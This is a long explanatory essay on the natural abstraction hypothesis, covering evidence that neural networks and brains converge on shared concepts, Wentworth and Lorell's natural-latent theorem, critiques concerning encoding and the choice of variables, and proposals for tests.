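With 100 items, an average rank of 5 gives 0.1, so A predicts B's neighbourhoods well. An average rank of 50, about chance level, gives 1. For familiar materials, weak models often had high values in both directions, so each had learned something different, as in the Anna Karenina scenario. For the unfamiliar molecules, most pairs had low values in both directions.

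The models agreed about the unfamiliar molecules because they missed the same things. They also now grouped according to their designs rather than their training data. Here the models were all prone to the same mistake, which shows that models can agree when they are wrong as well as when they are right. Researchers need to measure accuracy separately to tell the difference.

On familiar inputs, the results weaken the objection that models share only human categories, because photographers and writers don't determine how atoms attract each other. But much of the training data came from density functional theory, an approximate method people devised for calculating the energy of a group of atoms, and models could converge on its errors too. This is less of a concern for protein models, because the sequences come from organisms. Models given protein sequences and models given protein structures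 agreed nearly twice as strongly as the best comparable pairs for small molecules. But some of these models had trained on both, so they were not fully independent either.

### Comparisons with the human brain

None of this shows that humans share the models' concepts. The most direct test is to give people and models the same material and compare their internal activity. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 such studies from 2023 to 2025, all of which used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow.

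In 22 of the studies, researchers trained a linear map from a model's activations f(x) to the recorded response b(x) at each point in the brain. The usual score is the correlation between the prediction and the recording:

corr(b(x), w · f(x) + c)

López-Cardona and colleagues reason that if models and brains are both approaching a representation of the same world, whatever makes models more alike should also make them more like brains. The results they collected point in both directions:

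| Change to the model | Evidence that it increases similarity to the brain | Evidence that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Greater size | Scores rise with the logarithm of model size, so each doubling adds about the same amount | The rise shrinks or reverses after controlling for the number of activations |
| More training | Scores rise during training | Scores are close to their maximum after 100 million words, and better text prediction adds nothing |
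| Training to follow instructions | An average improvement of 6% across 25 models | No significant benefit when models are the same size |

The entry on the number of activations is the most damaging. A larger model gives the linear map more activations to use, which can improve the map's predictions even if the model has learned nothing relevant. The review describes a study in which Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and width to isolate what training added. By this measure, larger models did not match the brain better, and the contribution of training may even have decreased with size.

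Other studies suggest that some of the similarity is real. According to the review, Merlin and Toneva found that it persisted in the brain's language regions after they controlled for individual words and for how well the model predicted the next one. López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports the Platonic hypothesis, but acknowledge that neither scale nor prediction fully explains the match. Their conclusion about scale looks too favourable, given how much depends on the control for width. It is safer to say that language models contain information that helps predict the brain's response to language.

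That is much weaker than sharing concepts. As in the gear example, a linear map doesn't distinguish separate axes from blended ones, so the brain score cannot show whether the model divides up the world as people do. Each point in an fMRI scan also averages over a very large number of neurons. And the models did not learn independently of people, because they were trained on text that people wrote.

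### Mistakes that people do not make

Image classifiers and people give the same names to most ordinary photographs. But a researcher can easily make them disagree by changing every pixel very slightly, so that a classifier labels an apple a toaster while people still see an apple. Other classifiers often mislabel these pictures, called adversarial examples, even when they were made for just one classifier. Classifiers must therefore share some sensitivities that people lack.

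A simplified case shows how little two classifiers need to have in common for an adversarial example to transfer between them. Suppose that a classifier adds up 150,000 pixel values, each between 0 and 1, with positive and negative weights of about 0.001 in size. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the total adds 1.5, while random changes of the same size would typically move the total by only about 0.004. Now take a second classifier with weights of the same size, whose signs match the first's at 60% of the pixels. The picture made for the first classifier raises the second's total by 0.3, still far more than random changes would. So when adversarial examples transfer, the classifiers agree on something that people do not use, but they may not agree closely.

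*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* takes adversarial examples as a sign that classifiers have learned somewhat different abstractions from people's, which match on natural images but differ on images altered to fool the classifier. The post raises the same worry about an AI system's concept of "good". Its main evidence that the difference depends on design comes from Fort and colleagues. According to the post, they gave classifiers each image at several resolutions at once and required the answers to be consistent. This made the classifiers much harder to fool, and the changes that still fooled them now made sense to people. For instance, a cloud was turned into a mountain by adding a dark outline and using the cloud's white as snow, and an elephant was turned into a dinosaur by making it green and adding spikes.

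The post concludes that learners trained on internet images converge on human-like visual concepts, but only under some constraint that makes those concepts hold across scales. The result can also be read as more favourable to natural abstraction. Objects look larger or smaller as a viewer moves, but a cloud is still a cloud. If copies of an image at different resolutions are treated as separate observables, redundancy requires that each copy alone reveal the concept. The outline of a mountain meets this requirement, but a faint pattern of pixel changes usually doesn't, because shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels and cancels much of the pattern.

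On that reading, Fort and colleagues made the classifiers more human by giving them a kind of redundancy that people encounter whenever they walk towards something, but that ordinary training on single photographs leaves out. A learner in the same world with only one fixed camera might gain nothing by relying on the outline rather than the pixels.

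## Which convergence findings would the theory still have to explain?

The translation theorem guarantees that if two agents make the same predictions, any mediator one uses determines any natural latent the other uses. Much of what researchers have found in networks goes beyond this guarantee. In the table below, the theorem *entails* a finding that follows whenever the theorem's conditions hold. It *permits* a finding if it covers the case but also allows other outcomes. It is *silent* on a finding that concerns something outside its terms, such as distance.

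| Finding | What the theorem implies | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Models agree on neighbours, but their agreement on distances is doubtful | Silent | Relabelling a latent variable can change its neighbours and distances without affecting mediation or redundancy |
| Lenc and Vedaldi joined early layers of image networks with affine maps | Entails that some map exists for natural latents, silent on its form | The map can be any function, however complicated |
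| Paulo and Belrose found that two autoencoder runs share only some features | Permits | Only natural latents have to carry over, and a network may spread one over several features |
| Clock and pizza networks add numbers in different ways | Silent | The theorem concerns what information a latent variable holds, not the steps of a computation |
| The geometry of a representation depends on the training tasks | Silent | Networks with different tasks predict different observables |
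| Adversarial examples transfer between classifiers but do not fool people | Permits | Learners may share concepts that are not natural latents |
| Huh and colleagues found that alignment grows with capability | Silent | The theorem compares agents that already make the same predictions |

The theorem does not constrain which values a network places near each other, and this follows from the definitions. Suppose a natural latent has eight values, the temperatures 10°, 20° and so on up to 80°. One network places them along a line in order, and another places them in the order 50, 10, 70, 30, 80, 20, 60, 40. Both encode exactly the same information, so under the theorem they have the same concept, even though no two temperatures adjacent in the first network are adjacent in the second. Gröger and colleagues found that real networks agree far better than this on broad neighbourhoods, which the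 theorem does not explain.

The weaker agreement on distances also needs an explanation. It may arise because straight lines are the wrong way to measure distance in a curved representation. You and colleagues tried an alternative that estimates the curvature from how the points around each item vary. With that measure, agreement still weakened in much the same way when the test became stricter, so straight-line measurement is probably not the main cause.

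For modular addition, the theorem guarantees either nothing useful or only the answer. If a and b are independent and uniformly distributed, then any two of a, b and c = a + b (mod p) are independent, so anything recoverable from a alone and also from b alone must be constant. If the pair (a, b) is instead treated as one observable and c as the other, then c is an exact natural latent, and any mediator between the two must determine it. Neither choice of observables gives a reason to expect the circles that both clock and pizza networks use.

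The theorem does not explain why alignment grows with capability. Better models should agree more in their predictions, but the translation can fail when predictions agree only approximately, and the theorem gives no rate at which concepts should converge as predictions do. It is therefore compatible with both a steady rise in alignment and the levelling-off that Koepke and colleagues saw in newer models.

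Park also shows that having the right information may not be enough for a network to use it. Park taught the seven-task network about the invented Atlantic cities through one task at a time, with a small amount of training on the others. When the network learned the cities through angles, it could also use them to a significant degree in the other tasks. When it learned them through distances, it could use them only for distances, even though distances to a few known cities are enough to fix a city's position. The similarity between the representations in networks trained on each task alone partly predicted the transfer between two tasks.

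### Information and encoding

Most of these silences have one source, which Chan, Lang and Jenner identified in 2023: the theory describes information but not how a learner encodes it. Their example is a one-way permutation, a reversible function f that is easy to compute but practically impossible to undo. Suppose that Alice's natural latent is a string x of 256 bits and Bob stores only f(x). Since f is reversible,

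H(x | f(x)) = 0

and Bob's latent variable fully determines Alice's, as the theorem requires. But to recover x, Bob might have to try up to 2²⁵⁶ strings. If networks encoded concepts in this way, no connecting layer could translate between them, although the theorem would still hold.

Wentworth agreed entirely with this criticism and said that encoding had been his main project for the past month. The 2025 theorem does not answer it. Wentworth and Lorell say that natural latents make translation possible in principle, but that agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

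*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of information that takes limits on computation into account. Suppose an observer has to describe some data as briefly as possible, by giving a model and then whatever the model fails to predict, and can use only models that run within a fixed limit on computation. The information in the best such model is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that this observer can extract. On such an account, x and f(x) need not be interchangeable for an observer that cannot undo f. But epiplexity measures only the amount of structure, so two observers with the same score may still have different concepts.

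Some concepts are hard to learn but would be easy to use once learned. A reviewer of Chan, Lang and Jenner's post argued that a claim about all minds therefore needs learning theory, which studies how many examples and how much computation a learner requires. For example, let X₁ and X₂ be strings of 100 random bits, linked only by the rule that the total number of 1s at 50 particular positions in X₁ and 50 particular positions in X₂ is always even. Whether X₁ has an odd or even number of 1s at its 50 positions is then an exact natural latent, since either string reveals it and the strings are otherwise independent.

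A learner that solves systems of equations can find the 100 positions from little more than 200 examples. Gradient descent usually fails on problems like this, because a guess with 49 of the 50 positions right predicts no better than a random guess. A network that misses the rule makes slightly worse predictions, so the theorem's conditions do not hold and the example does not contradict it. But the example does count against the broader claim that most learners find the same abstractions, unless such rules are rare in the real world.

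Even when networks learn from the same kind of data, their encodings can depend on details of the training. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) describes small image networks trained on a task that depended on an object's shape and colour, while its size and orientation and the colours of the floor and walls varied at random. The paper's measure of abstraction in the last layer was lower when the initial weights were larger, and higher in deeper networks. The definition of a natural latent includes neither the initial weights nor the depth.

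### A theory that predicts linear maps

A theory can predict simple maps if it makes assumptions about encoding. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* derives linear maps from a model of an agent's beliefs about its environment. The model is a machine that receives an action, produces an observation and updates its hidden state. Simple maps are common. For instance, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) notes that an orthogonal map, which can only rotate or reflect, can align word embeddings from different languages.

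In the linear version, the state is a vector s, and the probability of any future sequence of observations is a linear function of s. Now imagine a table with a row for every possible history and a column for every possible future. Each entry is the probability of that history followed by that future, given the actions taken. Each row is then a linear function of the state that the history produces. If the model has no spare dimensions, one can also recover the state from the row. Any two such minimal models of the same behaviour are therefore related by

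s_B = L s_A

where L is an invertible matrix. For example, a machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately needs two dimensions, because after any history it is about to print either a 0 or a 1.

Unlike the theorem for natural latents, this result also tolerates small disagreements. If the predictions of two machines differ by at most a small enough ε for every sequence of actions, one minimal linear model maps onto the other with an error of at most 2Γε, where Γ depends on the behaviour. The restriction to linear models is essential. The paper shows that without it, even a simple behaviour can have implementations that do not all reduce to a common one, for any allowed error below the maximum.

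Whether trained networks contain minimal linear models is an open question. The paper suggests generating data from known minimal linear models, training modern networks on that data and looking for the models in the networks' activations, but it does not report such an experiment.

### How to divide the world into variables

Natural latents also depend on how one divides the world into observables. Chan, Lang and Jenner consider two particles on a line that are always on the same side of the origin. Suppose that the side is left or right with equal probability, and that each particle's position is random within one unit of the origin on that side. The side is an exact natural latent of the two positions, X₁ and X₂. But one could equally well describe the particles by their centre of mass and their separation:

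M = (X₁ + X₂)/2 and D = X₂ − X₁

M and D together contain the same information as the two positions. The side can still be inferred from M, but D, the separation, contains no information about it because its distribution is the same on both sides. The side is therefore no longer redundant, and no longer a natural latent.

Wentworth replied that the world's local and causal structure strongly favours one division. He argued that it would make no sense to mix the states of five distant patches of spacetime, and that an agent's senses will not generally deliver them mixed. One can still choose how to describe each patch, but he thinks this choice does not matter for natural abstraction. One of the three critics answered that a centre of mass and the distances from it are a reasonable description of many particles, and that many small local changes of description, if they overlap, can add up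 to one that involves a large number of variables.

Locality is more helpful for some data than for others. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually record neighbouring parts of a scene. For text, it is less clear whether the observables should be words, sentences or whole documents, and different choices could produce different natural latents.

Adragna raises a related problem in an online comment: any dataset seems to contain a huge number of natural latents, so which ones should we expect an AI system to learn? A collection of 20 dogs has about a million subsets. The dogs in any subset share whatever makes them dogs, but they may also share other features, such as having three legs and grey fur. For a fixed set of observables, a natural latent is unique up to relabelling, so the many latents come from different choices of observables. The dogs in many of the subsets have nothing distinctive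 in common, but the theory needs a rule for choosing among the other subsets.

Researchers might be able to discover suitable variables automatically. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) describes a method that finds high-level variables from low-level measurements without an expert to propose them. On a small network that had learned a divisibility task, one recovered variable had an average correlation of 0.80 with a concept the network might have been using. Two other concepts scored 0.55 and 0.32 on a measure of dependence, compared with at most 0.14 for negative controls. A low score is hard to interpret because the network may solve the problem in another way. Someone also still has to choose the low-level measurements.

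Wentworth also accepted the criticism that the early theorems concerned infinite limits, while people use abstractions at finite distances. The 2025 theorem gives explicit error bounds, which address much of this criticism.

### What would count as a test?

In 2025 Wentworth said that anyone trying to apply this work directly to large language models is probably very deeply confused about natural abstractions, language and intelligence. He intends to develop a theory of agency before putting it into practice.

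A reasonable argument for his caution is that a language model predicts text, so the natural latents of its observables are primarily facts about text. The model learns about gears and dogs only through what people write about them. However, Wentworth and Lorell's paper cites interpretable features in neural networks, the merging of separate models and the results of Huh and colleagues as evidence that concepts converge. The presence of a predicted concept in a language model should count in favour of the theory only if its absence would count against it.

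A useful test needs a falsifiable prediction, and the theorem provides only part of one. It implies that a natural latent must be recoverable from any mediator, but not that other concepts will be missing. The second prediction has to come from the wider hypothesis that learners rely on a small, shared set of information.

The researchers must also choose the observables before seeing the results. Whenever an input determines its label, the label is an exact natural latent between the two, so someone who chose the observables afterward could count almost any useful concept as natural.

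Researchers could test whether the natural-latent conditions predict which concepts networks share. They would calculate the mediation and redundancy errors of 40 candidate concepts, then publish a list of the 20 that they expect separately trained networks to share. The listed and unlisted concepts should be equally common in the data and equally useful for the training task, since most theories would expect networks to share common and useful concepts. A concept should count as shared only if it still translates correctly between networks on kinds of input that the researchers did not use to fit the map between them. If the networks shared 18 of the listed concepts and only 6 of the others, the conditions would have explained something that frequency and usefulness did not. If they shared 12 from each group, the conditions would not have helped predict which concepts are shared.

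**Synthetic worlds with known natural latents.** The calculation is easier in a world the researchers have built. One candidate is the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and tend to line up with their neighbours. Below a critical temperature, most magnets in a large grid point the same way. Two distant regions then both reveal the overall direction and are otherwise nearly independent, so the direction is an approximate natural latent. Well above that temperature, distant regions are almost independent. The theory therefore predicts a shared concept and the temperatures at which it should appear.

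This test would be easy to pass because the overall direction is also the most conspicuous pattern in the data. The odd-or-even rule is the opposite case, a natural latent that networks would probably miss. The most informative worlds would have both a natural latent that networks can learn and a more conspicuous pattern that is not redundant under the chosen division.

Park's world of cities, whose coordinates are known, is the closest existing experiment. But Park did not measure mediation or redundancy, and the cities had no other hidden properties that the networks could have learned instead.

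If two learners explored the same rooms, one receiving only sound and the other only depth measurements, and still arrived at the same concepts, a shared type of input could not be the reason. *Social-JEPA* (2026) reports something similar for world models trained separately on different views of one environment. The models learned by predicting their own internal representation of an observation instead of the observation itself, and an approximately linear map related one model's representations to another's.

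The paper's explanation is that a model with no prediction error still has none after any invertible linear change of coordinates. This shows that two models can differ by a linear map, but it doesn't rule out more complicated differences. The paper has to assume that both models learn the same predictive factors and that training does not push them into incompatible nonlinear coordinates. Some of the agreement could also come from the models' common training objective.

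The translation theorem does not apply directly to learners with different sensors, because the learners predict different observables. An extended theory would have to identify concepts that are natural latents for each sensor separately, and then predict that both learners will find them.

Wentworth said in 2023 that he had run some fairly simple checks the previous summer on networks trained on handwritten digits. The checks used his earlier idea of information that remains relevant at a distance, not redundancy or minimal latent variables. There appears to be no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which researchers calculated the natural-latent conditions in advance and then tested whether separately trained networks shared the predicted concepts.

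## Do the findings make the theory redundant?

Since 2021, researchers have measured convergence in many ways without using the theory of natural abstraction. This suggests an argument that nobody needs the theory:

1. Wentworth began the theory to find out whether different minds share concepts.
2. Researchers can now find this out by comparing trained networks directly.
3. If people can answer a theory's question without the theory, they do not need it.

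The argument works only if the question in the first premise is still the theory's main purpose.

### The original plan

The first premise fairly describes how the project began. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* describes the hypothesis as ultimately an empirical claim, and the project as building the tools to test it. Wentworth planned two experiments on detailed simulations of physical systems. He would compute which information about one part of a system stays relevant to distant parts, then check whether a small summary could hold that information and whether people would recognise the summary as a concept. In a third experiment, he would train a network in a simulated environment whose abstractions he already knew, and look for them inside the network.

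A reader asked whether it would be enough for different systems to make the same predictions and recommendations. Wentworth said no, because the hypothesis is about the systems' internal structures. The convergence researchers compare representations, so their evidence is at least about internal structure.

The theory grew because the first experiments were too hard to run. A chair divided into 20 patches of wood, each with ten possible states, has 10²⁰ combinations of states, too many to list with their probabilities. Wentworth hoped to avoid such lists by using linear approximations, which describe how a system responds to small changes around one state. But many physical systems are chaotic, and the information that survives chaos depends on the behaviour of the whole system, which can't be worked out from one small region. By September 2021, in an update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction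 Hypothesis*, he described himself as back to "glacially slow theorizing".

That work led to what he calls the Telephone Theorem, after the party game. As information passes through more and more layers of a system, each part is eventually either conserved perfectly or lost completely. The information that survives is carried by quantities on which distant parts of the system agree exactly, such as a conserved energy. Finding these quantities means solving equations, which is hard but much easier than summing over every combination of states. Wentworth thought he was very close to a program that could take a simulation and return its abstractions.

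Convergence research has mostly addressed the third experiment, usually in environments whose abstractions nobody knew in advance. It does not replace the first two, because we cannot tell from a similarity score between networks whether a small summary of a physical system contains all the information that is relevant far away. So the second premise holds for only one part of Wentworth's original question, whether learners converge, and mainly for broad categories.

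### The exchange of 2023

Chan, Lang and Jenner came close to making the redundancy argument when they contrasted the theory's lack of tests with the progress of researchers who looked inside networks. They noted that in April, September and December 2021, Wentworth had seemed optimistic about running experiments soon. They accepted that experiments sometimes need theory first, but were unsure whether the theory was much closer to a major test in March 2023 than it had been two years earlier. They also advised against treating its theorems as significant evidence for most of the hypothesis.

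Wentworth replied that he already had a lot of evidence for a rough version of natural abstraction, though not all of it was in a form others could check. The remaining work was to get the details right. He said it was no coincidence that these were also the details for which it is hard to tell whether an experiment measures the right thing.

He was relying on a principle from his essay *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring* (2022). At a startup, he had tested many changes to the sign-up pages and taken the results as evidence of what users cared about. He later discovered that sign-ups depended mainly on how long the server took to respond. Changing the order of two screens had helped because it hid the delay, regardless of what the screens contained. He concluded that most experiments do not measure what the experimenter thinks they do.

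The essay's remedy, however, is to measure many more things. It retells the physicist Richard Feynman's story of an experimenter who wanted rats to go to the third door from wherever he released them. They kept returning to the door where they had last found food. He repainted the doors, disguised the smell of the food and covered the corridor, but the rats could still tell which door it was. He eventually found that they recognised it by the sound of the floor, and he fixed this by setting the corridor in sand. He needed persistence more than a theory of how rats navigate. The essay also suggests that tools for interpreting networks may be a major bottleneck in AI research, which fits the critics' preference for empirical work at least as well as Wentworth's preference for theory.

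Wentworth's reply is more convincing when researchers have not defined what they want to measure. Feynman's experimenter knew what he meant by the third door, but someone who asks whether two networks have the same concept must first decide what would count as the same, and they cannot settle that by taking more measurements of the networks.

### What the disputes over scores required

The later disputes over similarity scores contain both kinds of problem. Wentworth was right that researchers could misread their measurements, since CKA scores partly reflected the width of the networks and the number of layers compared. But Gröger and colleagues corrected for this with statistics. They point out that the highest of many chance scores is a familiar problem with a classical solution. If chance scores have mean μ and a typical spread of σ, the expected highest of M scores is at most

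μ + Cσ√(log M)

where C is a constant. Going from 4 pairs of layers to 768 makes the second term about 2.2 times as large. The formula also shows a drawback of measuring more things, which a reader of Wentworth's essay pointed out: with more variables, some will correlate by chance.

You et al. then challenged the result with ordinary experimental design, varying scale and distance separately. Neither group needed a theory of abstraction to find a flaw in earlier work.

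Statistics cannot settle which kind of similarity matters. Gröger and colleagues acknowledge that representational similarity has no true scale to check a score against. Even if everyone agreed that two models share neighbours but not distances, whether the models "share a representation" would depend on whether distances matter, which further calibration could not show.

An engineer can often choose a score based on what the system is for, without any theory of concepts. A search engine that returns the ten documents closest to a query needs only the right neighbours. A filter that rejects every document beyond a fixed distance also needs the right distances.

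The natural abstraction hypothesis comes with no such application, so testing it requires an account of what a shared concept is. The theory of natural latents supplies one. If L_A and L_B are two networks' latent variables, a score in the spirit of the theory would be

H(L_A | L_B) + H(L_B | L_A)

This is zero when each variable determines the other. It ignores both neighbours and distances, so it would not help either side in the dispute over them. Researchers who care how easily one network can use another's representation would want a theory that also covers encoding, such as the identifiability theorems, which predict linear maps between some networks. Choosing a measure can therefore require a theory, but not necessarily a theory of natural abstraction.

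### Translators that work without proofs

The practical version of the redundancy argument is that engineers do not need to know why concepts match. A trained translator can already match text embeddings from different models, and one dictionary of features can describe four language models well. If these tools pass their tests, engineers can use them without waiting for a theorem.

The usual answer is that a test shows how a tool performs on inputs like those in the test, while a guarantee would cover new conditions as well. Wentworth explains in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) why the difference matters when someone uses a measure to choose between options. Small errors are harmless if they are small everywhere. Let U be what people really want and V a measure that is never wrong by more than ε. If x is the best option according to U and y is the best according to V, then

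U(y) ≥ V(y) − ε ≥ V(x) − ε ≥ U(x) − 2ε

so choosing by V costs at most 2ε.

A low *average* error gives no such protection. Suppose an AI system uses a translated concept of safety to score 10,000 plans from 0 to 1, then picks the plan with the highest score. It scores 9,900 of them to within 0.01 of the correct value, but gives the other 100 a perfect score whatever their merits. If none of the 9,900 should score above 0.95, the system will always choose one of the 100, even though 99% of its scores are accurate.

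Wentworth wants definitions of concepts to be as robust as the definition of mutual information in information theory. His example is a device that must not reveal its internal signals through stray radio waves. Zero correlation between the radio waves and the signal does not guarantee this. If the signal X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the device emits X², the correlation is zero, yet a listener can always tell whether the signal was 0. If the mutual information is zero, no listener can learn anything about the signal from the radio waves.

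Nobody has a usable guarantee of this kind for concepts in trained networks, and this is the best reply in the engineers' defence. Before relying on Wentworth and Lorell's theorem under new conditions, an engineer would have to run more tests to check that the networks' predictions still agree there. Even if they did, the translator the engineer had trained might be wrong.

Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that people can do a lot of useful probability theory without measure theory, which gives it a rigorous foundation. They offer this as an analogy against the claim that researchers must understand abstraction before they can define what it means for an agent to have values, but they say the analogy is too loose to refute that claim.

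It also supports the engineers only up to a point. Even without measure theory, probability has exact rules for simple cases. They can be used to prove that two fair, independent dice have a 1 in 36 chance of both showing six, even if nobody has ever thrown them. Embedding translators have worked on past inputs, but there is no comparable rule for when they will work.

Vaccination may be a closer parallel. Wentworth notes in his essay on measurement that Edward Jenner's trial established one vaccine, and that almost a century passed before anybody developed another. Louis Pasteur then studied bacteria under a microscope, and several vaccines followed quickly. Engineers who use translators without understanding them might similarly succeed in one case and struggle to repeat it in others. But Pasteur's advance came from an instrument and what he learned with it, so this history supports finding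 out why translation works but gives no particular reason to use a mathematical theory to do so.

### What the theory is for now

Wentworth's aims have grown since 2021, and comparing models cannot achieve all of them. One aim he describes in *The Plan − 2023 Version* concerns human values. Someone who plants a tree wants the tree itself to be healthy, not just to believe that it is. In the planter's model of the world, "the tree" is a latent variable, so stating the wish precisely requires saying which part of the world that variable refers to. Showing that another model has a matching variable does not answer this, because the same question arises for that model.

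Another aim is to find the right units for interpreting networks. Researchers have tried neurons, directions in the activations and components of the weights, partly because these are easy to measure. Many of these units respond to several unrelated things. Wentworth takes this as a sign that researchers should have discovered the units instead of choosing them. Convergence data can help identify candidates, since a feature that reappears in most runs is a better candidate than one that does not. But recurrence does not prove that a feature is the correct unit, because the same tool can produce the same artefact every time.

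He hopes that work on environments and work on learners will eventually combine into what he calls a "grand theorem" about which structures inside a trained or evolved system tend to match the natural abstractions in its surroundings. Researchers could then train a network on an environment and examine those structures to identify the environment's natural concepts. This would be a new version of the thermometer for abstractions, with a network as part of the instrument.

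Natural latents are no longer the main focus of this work. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth reports that he and Lorell spent most of 2023 and 2024 on them but are now looking for the next step and don't yet know what it will be. One gap is encoding, as the critics pointed out in 2023. Another is that natural latents may identify the variables in a scientific law without giving the law. For a gas, they might pick out energy, volume and the number of particles, but not the equation that relates these to pressure.

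Wentworth describes two approaches to the remaining problems. The first starts from the physical world, and his main example is a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about how they are moving. If every collision multiplied it by ten, an error of one part in 10³⁰ would grow to the size of the whole quantity after 30 collisions. Soon only the energy, the volume and the number of particles help predict the gas. This is true for any observer who starts with some uncertainty, whether a person, an alien or a superintelligence. Comparing existing networks can support a conclusion about learners that nobody has built only by assuming that they will resemble the existing ones.

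The second approach starts from learners. Researchers would train networks of several designs on images or video of the physical world, work out what each one represents and how, and look for what they have in common. They would then try to infer general laws about how networks come to represent patterns in their data. This approach needs the convergence findings as data, so the findings don't make the theory redundant. But if researchers build a theory to fit these findings, the same findings cannot also confirm it.

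Progress on this second approach has been slower, and its foundations are disputed. Wentworth expects it to need something like singular learning theory, a mathematical account of which solutions a learner will favour. One commenter on the 2025 update objects that the basic version of that theory describes a learner that considers every possible setting of its weights, whereas real training searches nearby settings step by step. The commenter expects the time needed to find a solution to grow exponentially with the number of parts that must be in place before any of them is useful. That number is 1,000 if a 1,000-part solution works only when complete, but at most 50 if the network can build it from useful chunks of up to 50 parts. What networks share may therefore depend on which concepts they can learn gradually, and researchers will probably have to train networks to find out.

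Other commenters doubt that any theory of this kind will achieve the larger aims. One complains that Wentworth and Lorell generalise from a few examples and treat a particular object, such as one rigid body, like a category such as "tree". Another compares looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for a formula for a strong economy, which depends on many separate ideas. Both objections concern whether the theory can succeed, so they would apply even if nobody had observed convergence.

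Chan, Lang and Jenner found the larger aims plausible but were not convinced that the theory's current direction was the best way to reach them. Wentworth agreed that it should not yet be clear to outsiders why research on agency needs a theory of abstraction. He thinks people come to see the need by working on those problems and repeatedly failing because they lack such a theory. That may be a good reason for him to continue, but it gives others little to check.

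## Do the findings make the theory more urgent, or only better motivated?

Convergence gives even people who have never worked on agency a reason to care about the theory. In their 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell make this case by citing both the findings about neural networks and the fact that people manage to communicate at all. But nobody has the mathematics to guarantee that concepts will match, and Wentworth and Lorell offer their theorem as a foundation for that mathematics.

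One of their examples is a baby who learns a new word from a handful of uses. Five yes-or-no examples can distinguish at most 2⁵ = 32 possible meanings, while a word could pick out any of about a million subsets of just 20 toys. The baby must therefore have ruled out nearly all of these meanings before hearing the word. This needs an explanation, but it doesn't show whether the restriction comes from the world or from the human brain.

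In an online debate about AI safety research, one participant complained that mathematical theories of this kind have too little contact with reality. Another replied that natural abstraction was an exception. They thought it was the theoretical programme most likely to succeed, and wanted it funded, because the hypothesis seems to hold to some extent for today's AI. They cited an experiment in which models' representations still matched on data unlike their training data. The first participant answered that the experiment was only a table of correlations with no account of the method. Even a careful version would be hard to interpret, since Edamadaka and colleagues found that models of matter can represent unfamiliar molecules similarly because they all fail to capture the same information.

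The second participant may still be right about which theory to fund, because the theory of natural abstraction can be tested against the convergence between networks. But being the best of several theoretical programmes does not necessarily make it urgent.

### How much should convergence change anyone's mind?

Wentworth gives the findings little weight. When someone asked him whether vec2vec, the translator that works without matched examples, was evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, he said it was in the technical sense of raising the probability, but that in practice the right way to think about it is "it's probably irrelevant". By default, he applies the warning in his essay on measurement to every experimental paper on machine learning. Maria Brbić, who worked on calibrating similarity scores, had a related doubt about earlier work. In EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same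 view of the world?* (2026), she recalls that her team kept asking what the scores meant.

Even if vec2vec measured exactly what it seems to measure, it would be weak evidence. *An Ontology of Representations* (2026) argues that current systems converge on the human-scale world as people record it. If that is right, models that all learned from human text should match anyway.

The table uses invented probabilities to compare this kind of finding with a test that better distinguishes the natural abstraction hypothesis from the view that shared data alone explains convergence. It starts with even odds between the two.

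| | Embeddings of human text match | A more discriminating test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if the hypothesis is true | 95% | 80% |
| Chance of success if only shared data matters | 80% | 20% |
| Probability of the hypothesis after a success | 54% | 80% |
| Probability of the hypothesis after a failure | 20% | 20% |

For the first column, the probability of the hypothesis after a success is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%. Success in this test is more likely under the hypothesis than success in the other test, but the same is true under its rival.

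Similar papers together provide less evidence than they would if their results were independent. Ten independent results would raise the probability to about 85%. But if shared data is enough to make one pair of text models match, it is probably enough for the next pair too. In the extreme case, the first result shows that shared data is enough, and the other nine leave the probability at 54%.

The person who asked Wentworth about vec2vec also asked what result would change his mind, and suggested a match between embeddings of English and embeddings of another language. This would be a somewhat better test because the models would have no training text in common. But people with similar bodies and lives wrote both sets of text, so similarities in the data could still explain a match.

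A change from 50% to 54% in the probability of a hypothesis rarely matters to a decision about research. If a programme has value only when the hypothesis is true, its expected value rises by about 8%. That could change a close decision, but not one where the programme already seemed worth ten times its cost, or a tenth of it.

### If failures don't count, successes can't

The probabilities in the table are based on the assumption that a failure to converge would have counted against the hypothesis. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post on LessWrong, doubts that defenders of the hypothesis would treat a failure that way. They can attribute a missing concept to the learner's sensors, as when a learner with a black-and-white camera has no concept of blue, or to the learner's environment, as when someone who has never seen a laptop has no concept of one.

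The post also describes a game on a grid of 36 squares, each black or white. An agent moves a cursor and can flip the colour of the square under it. At the end it scores a point for every black square in the top half and every white square in the bottom half. A program could store 72 rules, one for each combination of square and colour. With concepts of "top half" and "bottom half", it needs only four. A learner with unlimited memory does not need to form these concepts. If the points are instead for white squares on the rim and black squares in the middle, a learner with limited memory will form concepts of "rim" and "middle".

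If a defender can excuse all of these failures, the hypothesis is in danger of claiming only that learners agree when they are alike in every relevant way. The laws of probability make the problem precise. If H is the hypothesis and E is the finding that two learners converge, then

P(H) = P(E) P(H | E) + P(not E) P(H | not E)

The current probability is an average of what it would become after a success and after a failure, so if a failure would leave it unchanged, a success must too. Someone who would have explained away a mismatch between embedding models therefore cannot claim even the small increase to 54%.

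In the discussion below the post, a defender of the hypothesis agreed that learners need to interact with mostly the same environment, but denied that they need similar senses, goals or constraints. The defender said that a lack of convergence between learners with different goals or constraints would be one of the standard ways to falsify the hypothesis. However, the learners' situations must reward fairly general abilities, and the learners must acquire them. People cannot see infrared or radio waves, for example, but developed concepts of both as their abilities grew. A weaker learner might use only some of the natural abstractions.

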